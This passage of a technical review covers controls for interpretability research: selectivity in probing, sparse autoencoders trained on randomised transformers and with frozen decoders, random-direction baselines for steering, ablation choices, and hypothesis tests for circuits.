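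These objections weaken the case against methods whose maps changed only partly, but not the case against guided backpropagation. Its maps stayed the same even when every layer was random, so the reason can't be lower layers that kept their trained weights, and this happened with photographs as well as digits. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by writing down beforehand what a working method should report for the random network, since that often shouldn't be completely different from what it reports for the trained one.

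### Control tasks for probes

In a probing experiment, both the network and the probe learn. Suppose a probe labels "walk" as a verb from BERT's activations. The network may have computed the word's role in the sentence. Or the activations may only identify the word as "walk", and the probe may have memorised that "walk" is usually a verb.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure the memorising in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which applies their method to part-of-speech data, gives the recipe in two steps:

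1. Assign every word in the vocabulary a random label from the real task's set. "Walk" might become an adjective.
2. Relabel the whole dataset accordingly, so that "walk" is an adjective wherever it occurs.

The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on the new labels and computes

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Each word in the control task must keep the same label throughout. If the labels were shuffled freely, the label for "walk" would vary between sentences, no probe could predict the held-out labels, and the control would not reveal a large probe's ability to memorise. With fixed labels, a probe that memorises well will also do well on held-out text. Suppose a small probe scores 96 percent on the real task and 70 percent on the control, while a large one scores 97 and 91. The large probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity,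 the gap between its two scores, is 6 points, compared with 26 for the small probe. Its accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about the activations.

For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as multi-layer ones and more selective. Multi-layer probes did better at the harder task of predicting which words in a sentence depend on which. Redesigning them could make them more selective with a small loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular method for restraining such probes, often didn't help.

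Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object to control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one label in a control task. The ideal solution to the control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for new words, which involves little linguistic knowledge.

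*Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows that selectivity can be misleading. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored about 94.3 percent on parts of speech and 74.5 percent on the control task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper considers that the assumption behind the control task may be wrong. Hewitt and Liang designed the task so that only the probe could learn it, but if that were true, the probe would score equally well on any activations. In practice, the probe can look up a word's label only if the activations reveal which word is present, so a high control score partly reflects how easy it is to read the word from them.

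In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov suggest a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer when the probe has memorised a separate label for each word than when it has found a simple rule, even though accuracy can be the same in both cases. They report that, unlike selectivity, their measure does not require tuning the probe.

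Others have adapted the control to information besides word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from one run of a model into another, called patching, will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the model's written reasoning than with late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 real probes beat their controls on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a success above a failure, where 0.5 is guessing. The average gap was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Both are more than half the distance between guessing and a perfect score, so position explains only part of the probes'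 performance.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show where the encoding came from. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and training tends to give nouns similar embeddings. A probe can therefore be highly selective on the tenth layer even if the nine layers before it have added nothing. To test whether the encoding came from the embeddings or from later layers, the researcher can keep the learned embeddings and randomise everything above them.

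### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control and several related experiments for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and kept 32 features active at a time.

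They made three random versions of each model. In the first, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the learned weights in that part of the model. The second did the same but kept the learned embeddings. The third was the model as its developers had initialised it, before any training. They also made a version of the trained model that should fail, by replacing a word's embedding with fresh noise each time the word occurred, so that two occurrences of "walk" had unrelated embeddings.

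They used an automated pipeline to score 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads passages where a feature is active and writes an explanation of the feature. It then reads passages with certain tokens marked and judges, from the explanation alone, which marks show where the feature was active. The result is again an AUROC.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise version stayed near 0.5. Sixteen sample features from the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. With that spread, the average of 100 features has a standard error of about 0.01, so sampling noise is unlikely to hide a large difference. In the smallest model, though, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. On the usual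 measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations, the trained and random models were much closer to each other than to the noise version.

Heap and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with ten times as much training text, five random seeds and different SAE sizes, with similar results. In one variation, they gave the SAE only twice as many features as the activations had dimensions and let just four be active at once. This SAE reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but its features' explanations scored about as well as before. The score therefore seems insensitive to how well the SAE reconstructs activations, as well as to whether the network was trained.

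The random networks with matched variance resembled the trained model more than the freshly initialised one did, probably because training changes the size of the weights as well as their pattern. A researcher who compares her model only with its state before training may therefore mistake a difference in scale for a difference in what the network has learned. Researchers also commonly measure how much worse a model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. This measure makes no sense for a random model, which predicts text terribly either way.

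An SAE can find sparse features in a random network for at least two reasons. Suppose the input x is a mixture of many features of which only a few are present at a time. In symbols, x = Dz + noise, where z is the list of features, mostly zeros, and D is the matrix that mixes them. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

Wx = WDz + W · noise.

The output contains the same few features, only mixed differently, and an SAE can recover them. The other possibility is that random networks create sparsity of their own. The team tested this with artificial data made of 512 features compressed into 256 numbers, with about five active at a time. SAEs represented this data far more sparsely than plain noise. After both passed through a small random network, most of the difference disappeared, which suggests that the network made even noise look sparse. The team doesn't say which effect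 matters more in transformers.

### How much of the result comes from the scoring

Some SAE researchers replied that the automated scoring method accounts for a good part of this. Many SAE features respond to just one token. An explanation like "active on the word *small*" is easy to write and check, so these features score well. A random network has plenty of them because each word keeps its own embedding throughout the network.

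The paper's own data support this reply. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has entropy near zero. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the sixteen sample features, it was 0.01 and 0.05 at the first layer and above 0.4 in all eight from the second half of the network. In the random models, it stayed low. In the paper's examples, features in random networks responded to single tokens, such as "trainers", "papers", "tasks" or "Stark", whether "Stark" was in the name of a Mississippi town, a lighting company or Tony Stark.

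Plotting each feature's score against its entropy, which is higher for features that respond to many different tokens, separates the trained model from the random ones better than the average score does. In the random models, features with higher entropy generally had worse explanations. The trained model also had some high-entropy features with good explanations, but an average over 100 features hides them. The finding is therefore a serious problem for the average score and a much smaller one for SAEs. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs find only what is in a random network.

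Earlier comparisons had favored the trained networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing transformer than from one with random weights. Chess may be a fairer test than text for claims about abstract features, because a random network can't represent a knight fork by passing along a single token.

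The researcher with the French feature can use all this. In the SAE from her randomised model, she will probably find some French features that respond to "les" or "dans". If her own feature responds to hundreds of different French words and nothing in the random SAE does, she has good evidence that it reflects something the model learned. (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concerns a different control, which keeps the model and randomises parts of the SAE.)

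On one A100 graphics card, the analysis took about an hour per version for the 70- and 160-million-parameter models, and about 70 hours per version for the largest. The final runs took 435 hours in total, and preliminary and failed runs took roughly as long again. A researcher unsure of her pipeline should probably try it on a small model first, though the largest model had the more worrying result.

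### What random layers keep

The small demonstration by Méloux and colleagues, which uses film reviews and a randomised BERT, mixes two problems. The correlations between single axes and sentiment were weak, and the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons. They don't expect the correlations to survive a correction, so that half of the demonstration has the same flaw as the dead salmon study. The harder cases are results that are far above chance but no better than those from a random network.

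The newest version of the paper formally tests trained BERT against 100 randomised networks, up from 20 in an earlier version. This lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.0099 and keeps p below 0.05 even if four random networks match the trained one. Still, no layer passes the test on sentiment, so the earlier negative result wasn't just due to having so few random networks.

Random networks do this well because a random layer destroys very little. Suppose a probe can read a property from a layer's input x by computing v · x, and the layer multiplies x by a random square matrix W. Such a matrix almost always has an inverse, so the researcher can use the probe v′ = (Wᵀ)⁻¹v on the output instead. Then

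v′ · (Wx) = v · x

for every input, and the two probes make exactly the same predictions. Real layers also contain steps that can lose information, but a transformer adds each layer's output to its input, so much of the original gets through anyway.

In the sentiment experiment, the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in a review. At the bottom of the network, leaving aside the numbers that mark word positions, this average is

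(c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + …) / n,

where cᵢ is how often word i occurs, eᵢ is its random embedding and n is the length of the review. A linear probe on this average is a classifier based on word counts, seen through a few hundred random directions. Counting words is a decent way to classify film reviews, and nobody has to train a transformer to do it.

When a probe succeeds on an untrained network, it refutes the claim that training created the information, but not the claim that the information can be decoded at that layer. Méloux and colleagues point out that the layers that failed to beat the random networks on parts of speech still contain that information, much of which is already available in the embeddings. A sentiment probe with this result can still be used as a low-compute detector, but it doesn't show that BERT learned to represent sentiment at layer six.

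Gurnee and Tegmark had reported that probes can recover the geographical coordinates of places from a language model's activations, which some people took as a sign of a "world model". Méloux and colleagues also repeated one of these probes on Pythia-160M. In random networks, the probe explained about 38 percent of the variation in coordinates at the last layer. But by the final layers, the trained model scored higher by about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores. Training therefore added geographical structure, but a comparison with chance alone would have overstated how much.

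Full randomisation is one of several options, and the best choice depends on the claim. A researcher can randomise a single block to test whether that block matters, or use partly trained checkpoints to find when during training the result appeared. She can also rotate the activations at random, which takes almost no computing. The rotation mixes all the neurons together but preserves everything a linear probe can use, so it can test the claim that one neuron represents French but not the claim that a linear probe can detect French. These controls also apply to methods other than probes and SAEs, and Méloux and colleagues cite work in which even causal methods produced explanations for random networks.

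## Replacing the learned parts of a sparse autoencoder with random ones

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained an ordinary SAE on it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the trained model and randomising part of the SAE. If the partly random SAE scores as well as an ordinary one, the score is poor evidence that the ordinary one learned the right features.

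### Three ways to freeze an SAE

An SAE's encoder computes how active each feature is in an activation x, and its decoder adds up the features' directions to rebuild x:

z = σ(W x + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

The rows of W are the reading directions and the decoder vectors dⱼ are the writing directions. The function σ sets most of the results to zero, while b and c are constants. Training adjusts W, b, c and all the decoder vectors to minimise

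‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …),

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, with λ setting the balance. Newer designs replace the penalty. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations in a batch of tokens, so that a chosen number are active per token on average, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. In all of them, the SAE gets credit for rebuilding x from few features, but not for finding the features that the language model uses.

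Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines. The *frozen decoder* keeps every decoder vector at its random starting value but trains the encoder, so training can change when each feature fires but not the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The *frozen encoder* keeps the encoder directions random and trains only the thresholds and the decoder. The *soft-frozen decoder* trains the encoder freely and lets the decoder vectors move, but each vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

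### A test with known features

Before using a language model, the team tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point was the sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. In one version of the data, every feature was equally likely to be active. In the other, the probabilities ranged from about 6 percent down to about three in a million, which is closer to the long tail of rare features in language models. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, both matching the data. A true feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity to some decoder vector was above 0.8.

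With the long-tailed data, BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9 percent) and JumpReLU 225 (7 percent), and the reconstructions from both explained 71 percent of the variance in the data. A third design, Matryoshka, did about as badly, while the simpler TopK recovered 43 percent of the features. With equal probabilities, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered three each and explained 67 percent of the variance.

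So an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well with almost entirely wrong directions. But TopK's success shows that the right directions could be found, so the failure is specific to particular designs as trained here and doesn't extend to SAEs in general. A wrong sparsity setting can't explain it. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, found that SAEs mix correlated features when the number of active features is too low or too high, but in this test the number was right and the features were independent.

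The 9 percent figure also makes recovery look worse than it was, because the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. If the 297 features BatchTopK recovered were the 297 most frequent, they would account for about 60 percent of all feature activity in the data. Under the same assumption, the 225 features JumpReLU recovered would account for about half, and the 43 percent TopK recovered would account for nearly 99 percent.

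The artificial data may also be harder than real activations in one respect. In 100 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.1. With 20 features active, their overlaps with an absent feature typically add up to about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45, while a feature that is present gives a reading of about 1. Roughly 40 of the 3,180 absent features will therefore look as strong as a present one, even if the encoder uses the true direction of every feature. Gemma-2-2B, one of the language models in the study, has 2,304 dimensions, and the same estimate with 160 of 73,728 features active gives only about five. But real features are correlated, which could make them harder to separate.

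A later version of the paper adds SynthSAEBench, a larger artificial dataset with correlated features. On this dataset, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its best match was 0.64 for TopK with 20 active features, 0.83 for TopK with 100, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the other three designs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs of five designs on the same benchmark with its recommended settings and got averages of roughly 0.56 to 0.79. The two studies matched features differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests some of the poor recovery comes from the training settings.

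### Scores on two language models

Korznikov and colleagues then trained ordinary and frozen SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. They compared the two kinds of SAE on four measures, the first of which was explained variance.

To measure interpretability, they scored 200 randomly chosen features with an automated pipeline much like Heap and colleagues', but used plain accuracy on 100 passages as the score. For sparse probing, they picked the feature whose average activation differed most between texts with and without some property, such as being in a certain language, and trained a probe on that feature alone.

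The researchers tested causal editing with a benchmark called RAVEL. In "Paris is in France", they replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 features active per token. Each figure is the mean over three training seeds, plus or minus the standard deviation.

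| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 ± 0.004 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

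According to the abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the other two from the soft-frozen decoder, so no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all three metrics. For the frozen decoder in the table, the researchers drew random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, which raised its probing score from 0.669 to 0.692.

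The interpretability comparison comes from a single run, and the paper's text gives 0.88 where the abstract gives 0.87. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its features scoring above 0.7. Some features in the frozen SAEs were still quite abstract, such as one for words that express kindness.

Three seeds per version are too few to establish a close match. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference in causal editing is about plus or minus 0.10, so the trained SAE could be 0.09 better than the soft-frozen one or 0.11 worse. For probing with one feature, the trained SAE leads the frozen decoder by 0.03, plus or minus 0.05. Explained variance varied so little between seeds that its gap is clearly real. The drop from 0.852 to 0.785 raises reconstruction error by 45 percent, since the unexplained part grows from 0.148 to 0.215.

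Layer 12 is also where the baselines look best on single-feature probing. At layer 19, a trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.813 and the best baseline scored 0.736. When probes used five features instead of one, the trained SAEs led at all three places in the two models.

The causal editing scores outside layer 12 are nearly uninformative. One frozen SAE on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and a probing accuracy of 0.500, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. An edit that does nothing never changes the target fact and always preserves the others, so its score averages about 0.5. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 on Llama. Their edits hardly changed anything, so a baseline that does nothing could match them.

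On layer 12, where the trained SAE did edit facts, the frozen decoder scored 0.55, barely above that floor, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73. The paper's argument about causal editing therefore depends mostly on the soft-frozen decoder, whose vectors are only partly random.

### What the frozen SAEs could still learn

The interpretability and probing scores depend on when features fire, which the encoder determines, and not on the decoder's output. The encoder trained without restrictions in both the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen-decoder versions. Their good scores show that an encoder can learn readable features when the decoder is random or nearly so, but they don't show that random features are just as readable.

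The frozen encoder tests that second claim. It scored 0.083 lower than the trained SAE on single-feature probing, a gap of about five standard errors. Its score was still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute largely to the dictionary's size, since there are 73,728 features to choose from. The trained SAE offers the same number of features, so the gap is a reasonable estimate of what training the encoder added.

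The soft-frozen decoder needs a closer look, since a cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds stricter than it is. If r is a decoder vector's random start, the furthest the vector can move is

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any direction at right angles to r. The squared length of d is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so learned content can make up 36 percent of it. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, which leaves u almost completely free. Unrelated directions in that space have cosine similarities of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, in size. By moving as far as the rule allows, d can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with nearly any concept direction, which is 29 times as large.

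Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary concept direction having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any of the 73,728 random starts is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that the soft-frozen SAE can't be aligned with meaningful features, and that its scores come from combining nearly random directions efficiently. The calculation rules out a decoder vector that points exactly along the concept, but not one that has a similarity of 0.6 to it.

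Several such vectors can also work together. Suppose m features fire together, each with the same learned part u and a different random part. The random parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so the cosine similarity between the sum of the vectors and u is

0.6√m / √(0.36m + 0.64).

For one vector this is 0.6, for four it is 0.83 and for ten it is 0.92. Four features could therefore write a concept accurately enough to pass the 0.8 threshold of the artificial test, although each one alone would fail it. Without training anything, a researcher could test whether soft-frozen SAEs do this by taking a finished one, replacing each u with a random direction of the same length, and repeating the causal editing. If the score stayed at 0.73, the learned part of the decoder would be irrelevant to the result, as the paper suggests. If it fell to about 0.5, the learned part would be responsible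 for the higher score.

The idea behind this baseline is *lazy training*, in which a network reduces its error through small adjustments and stays close to its random start. The team observed that after 5 percent of training, a JumpReLU SAE had already reached an explained variance of 0.80, and most of its decoder vectors had hardly changed direction. After 10 percent, the similarities to the starting vectors were still concentrated near 0.8. But the final explained variance was 0.86, so training after the 5 percent mark removed about 30 percent of the remaining error. The published histograms stop at 10 percent, so they don't show how far the vectors moved after that.

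Paulo and Belrose's comparison of seeds is evidence against lazy training as a full account. Suppose two SAEs start from independent random vectors, and every decoder vector keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start, which leaves a weight of 0.6 on the learned direction u. Even if two features learn the same u, the similarity between them is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because their random parts are unrelated. Paulo and Belrose counted features as shared only if their similarity was above 0.7, and they still found that 30 to 42 percent reappeared under another seed. Those features must have moved much further from their starting points than the soft-frozen decoder allows.

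That may not hold for short training runs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity between decoders trained from different seeds with the similarity between random dictionaries. When computing power was limited, the similarity between seeds was within 1.5 percent of the random level, even though the reconstruction could look as if training had finished.

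### Weak metrics and weak SAEs

The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The conference version's abstract concludes more narrowly that current metrics are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and it specifies that three of the four designs failed the artificial test.

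The experiments support the narrower conclusion much better. When two SAEs get the same score, they may be equally good, or the score may be insensitive to the difference. Chanin, who describes the audit as complementary to the frozen baselines, gives several reasons to suspect the scores. He evaluated one fixed SAE with five different evaluation seeds and calculated the smallest reliable difference between two single evaluations. This threshold was 0.035 for single-feature probing, which is larger than the 0.029 difference between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder. For automated interpretability it was 0.016, so the trained SAE's lead of 0.02 or 0.03 there could be real.

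Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between variants that clearly exceeded the noise, and four of those measured reconstruction. On single-feature probing, a different variant scored highest with each seed. The benchmark often fails to distinguish ordinary SAEs from one another, so its difficulty distinguishing them from soft-frozen ones is less surprising.

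A steady score can also fail to reflect differences in quality. On artificial data, Chanin found that probing with 16 features was more than 99 percent accurate for almost every trained SAE, whether it had recovered the true features fairly well or rather poorly. The most reliable metric in the audit was a newer form of sparse probing based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study of SAEs on practical probing tasks. It uses 113 datasets instead of five, and with single-feature probes, a difference of 0.004 is enough to tell two SAEs apart. A natural next step would be to test the frozen baselines with it.

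For causal editing, repeating the evaluation would not reduce the uncertainty much. Chanin's five evaluations of the same SAE had a standard deviation of 0.001, compared with 0.049 across the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained from different seeds. Most of the uncertainty therefore probably comes from training, and reducing it requires training more SAEs.

At least one study has found a large gap between a trained SAE and a random one. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match corresponding items, including statements in formal mathematics and terms in different languages, and gives rare features more weight. Sparsity and this weighting could have explained the results, so the researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one that had the same 131,072 features and sparsity, and kept the weighting.

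They had also decided in advance how to interpret the outcome. If the trained SAE was significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 comparisons, their original claim would stand. If the random encoder was within noise of the trained SAE on at least eight, they would describe their method as a way of weighting rare features. The trained SAE won 16 of the 17 comparisons they eventually made and tied the other. They scored the matches by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The trained SAE's lead was 0.10 to 0.55 in formal mathematics, and 0.07 to 0.30 for terms in knowledge graphs and across languages. The random encoder also did worse than the language model's plain activations on every task.

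This result rules out the claim that SAEs learn nothing useful, but it can't show that each SAE feature is a concept the language model uses. The result also fits the pattern in the probing scores, since a single feature that matches by chance helps less on a task that needs many features to work together.

### What the control costs

Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics card to train each SAE. They recommend training all three baselines on the same data as the new SAE, with several seeds if possible, and judging the gap on each metric separately rather than giving a single pass or fail. With three seeds per baseline, this takes nine training runs, or 108 hours (four and a half days) on one card. That is short compared with months of research on a set of features, but nine times as long as training the SAE once. The relative increase is even larger for a researcher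 who downloaded her SAE already trained. Some researchers still use random baselines. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), for example, used five SAEs with random decoders alongside five ordinary ones.

A researcher can often begin with a control that requires no training. If she claims that a feature fires on French text, the decoder is irrelevant, and a search-matched null built from random reading directions is enough. If her feature does no better than this null on held-out text, she can drop the claim that the SAE was needed to find a French detector. If she also claims that adding the feature's direction makes the model write French, random reading directions can't test that, and she needs a control for the direction she adds.

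## Controls for causal claims about circuits and steering

If adding a direction makes a model write politely, the direction has an effect, but the effect may not depend on that particular direction, because many other changes of the same size also alter what a model does. If removing a component changes nothing, the model may still use that component in normal operation, because another component may have taken over its function when it was removed.

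### Random directions as a control for steering

Steering replaces an activation x with x + αv, where v is a direction of length 1 and α is the strength. In most language models, each layer first rescales its input to a standard length, so adding a large αv in any direction weakens the original content. If αv is three times as long as x and at right angles to it, the original content keeps only 1/√(1 + 3²), or about 32 percent, of its former strength. The model may then give short, generic replies, and an automatic scorer may count some of those as polite.

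A random-direction control measures how often this happens. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random direction by picking each coordinate from a bell curve, and rescale it to the length of the real one.
2. Add it at the same layer and token positions, on the same prompts, with the same strength.
3. Repeat the whole search. If the researcher tried eight strengths at five layers and reported the best result, each random direction also gets 40 attempts and keeps its best.
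4. Discard garbled replies by the same rule in both arms.
5. Do this for many directions, count how many score at least as well as the real one, and compute p as for the randomised networks.

Comparison with a single random direction can't give a p-value below 0.5, whereas comparison with 200 can give one as low as 0.005. The third step makes this a search-matched null by tuning the random directions as much as the researcher's own. Without that step, part of her direction's lead would come from the tuning alone.

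With 200 directions, 40 settings and 50 prompts, the full procedure requires the model to generate 400,000 replies. If we instead choose the layer and strength on one set of prompts, fix them, and compare all the directions on 50 new prompts, the comparison takes only 10,000. This tests whether any push of that size at that layer would have the same effect, but not whether a random direction would work better at some other setting.

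Random directions are also easy to beat when the push is weak. A weak push changes the politeness score by about α(g · v), where g is the gradient of the score. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has an absolute cosine similarity to g of about 0.02, and the best of 200 reaches about 0.06. A direction for formality or customer-service language could probably reach 0.1 and beat all 200, so the control can't show that the researcher's direction is specific to politeness.

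Shuffled labels give a stricter control than random directions. Researchers often build a steering direction by subtracting one average activation from another, such as the average on rude texts from the average on polite ones. For the control, they can assign the labels "polite" and "rude" at random, recompute the difference and rescale it to the original length. The result lies along directions in which activations vary between texts, which most random directions do not. To test whether the effect is specific to politeness, they can add directions for related concepts, such as formality, and check whether these raise politeness just as much.

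### When removing a component changes nothing

When either of two components can supply the information a model needs, removing just one has no effect, so a researcher who tests them one at a time concludes that neither matters. Removing both would reveal the mistake, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 144 attention heads (the components that move information between words), which form 10,296 pairs.

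The result also depends on how you remove the component. *Zero ablation* sets its output to zero, and *mean ablation* sets it to its average over the dataset. *Resampling ablation* replaces it with the component's output on another input, chosen at random. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) argues for resampling, partly because zeros and averages can give the rest of the network values it never normally receives.

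They illustrate another reason with a model made of three modules. It normally uses the first two, but during training, the second was sometimes switched off, so the model learned to use the third as a backup. If a researcher sets the second module's output to zero, the backup takes over and the second module seems irrelevant. If she resamples the output instead, the model receives a normal-looking but wrong signal, the backup stays off, and performance falls.

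The checklist *Criterion I5* recommends running all three kinds of ablation. If they do similar damage, the effect probably doesn't come from a peculiarity of the average activation. If the damage differs, as in the three-module example, that is a reason to look for a backup.

### Testing circuits against random circuits

A circuit claim implies that the chosen components can do the task and that the rest of the network isn't needed for it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns such claims into five statistical tests and applies the tests to six circuits.

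The researchers treat a model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers (MLPs), and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. A circuit is a set of edges that connects the input to the output. To run a circuit alone, the researchers have to assign values to the edges outside it, and for most of the published circuits they took these values from a corrupted input. In the "greater-than" task, a sentence says that a war began in 1973 and ended in "19", and the model should continue with a number above 73. The corrupted sentence starts the war in 1901, which removes the constraint and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

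Two of the circuits were synthetic. A tool called Tracr had compiled small programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuit was known, and these two served as positive controls. The other four came from published research:

- The *induction* circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Durs" with "ley" when "Dursley" has appeared earlier.
- The *docstring* circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
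- The *indirect object* circuit completes sentences like "Ann and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to" with "Ann".
- The *greater-than* circuit does the task with the years.

The first two are from small transformers with two and four layers, and the last two from GPT-2 small.

Three of the tests compare a circuit with an ideal. The *equivalence* test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to do better on a given input. Its null hypothesis is that the circuit does better on 40 to 60 percent of inputs. The *independence* test removes the circuit and checks whether the rest of the model still does well on the same inputs as the full model. Its null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores are unrelated, as they should be if the circuit contained everything relevant.

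The *minimality* test looks for unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and measured how much the score changed. They repeated this at least 1,000 times per circuit to estimate how much the score changes when the removed edge presumably does nothing. The null hypothesis for a real edge is that removing it changes the score more than at least 90 percent of these random removals do. If the test rejects this for any edge, the circuit isn't minimal.

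| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | reported both ways |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

According to the paper's main text, the docstring circuit passes the minimality test, but according to the appendix it fails, with fewer than half of its edges distinguishable from the random ones.

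The equivalence test is strict. It counts how often a circuit outperforms the full model but ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that was trivially worse on every input would score zero. The indirect object circuit outperformed the full model on 24 percent of inputs, and the other three circuits did so on 3 to 10 percent.

In all three tests, a circuit passes when the researchers fail to reject the null hypothesis, so low power makes a faulty circuit more likely to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. This may matter for the induction circuit, whose data came from only 40 text sequences. In the independence test, its measured dependence was 0.001, the same to three decimals as for the indirect object and docstring circuits, but it passed with a p-value of 0.669 while they failed with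 p-values of 0.01. In the minimality test, the correction for multiple comparisons also favours the circuit, because it makes an unnecessary edge harder to detect.

The other two tests compare the candidate circuit with random ones and reverse the burden of proof. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it had a chosen number of edges. The *sufficiency* test measures how closely each circuit's score matches the full model's. Its null hypothesis is that the candidate matches the full model more closely than a random circuit does less than 90 percent of the time. With 100 random circuits and a significance threshold of 0.05, the candidate has to beat at least 96 of them to pass.

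Outperforming random circuits of the same size would be weak evidence for a proposed circuit, because its proposers searched for a good one, while the random circuits were drawn without any search. The researchers therefore used larger random circuits. The indirect object and greater-than circuits still outperformed random circuits 90 percent of the size of the full model, and the induction and docstring circuits outperformed random circuits 30 percent of its size. A large enough random circuit will contain the whole candidate circuit by chance and should then perform about as well. The candidates' advantage shrank roughly as this became more likely, which fits the claim that they contain the important edges.

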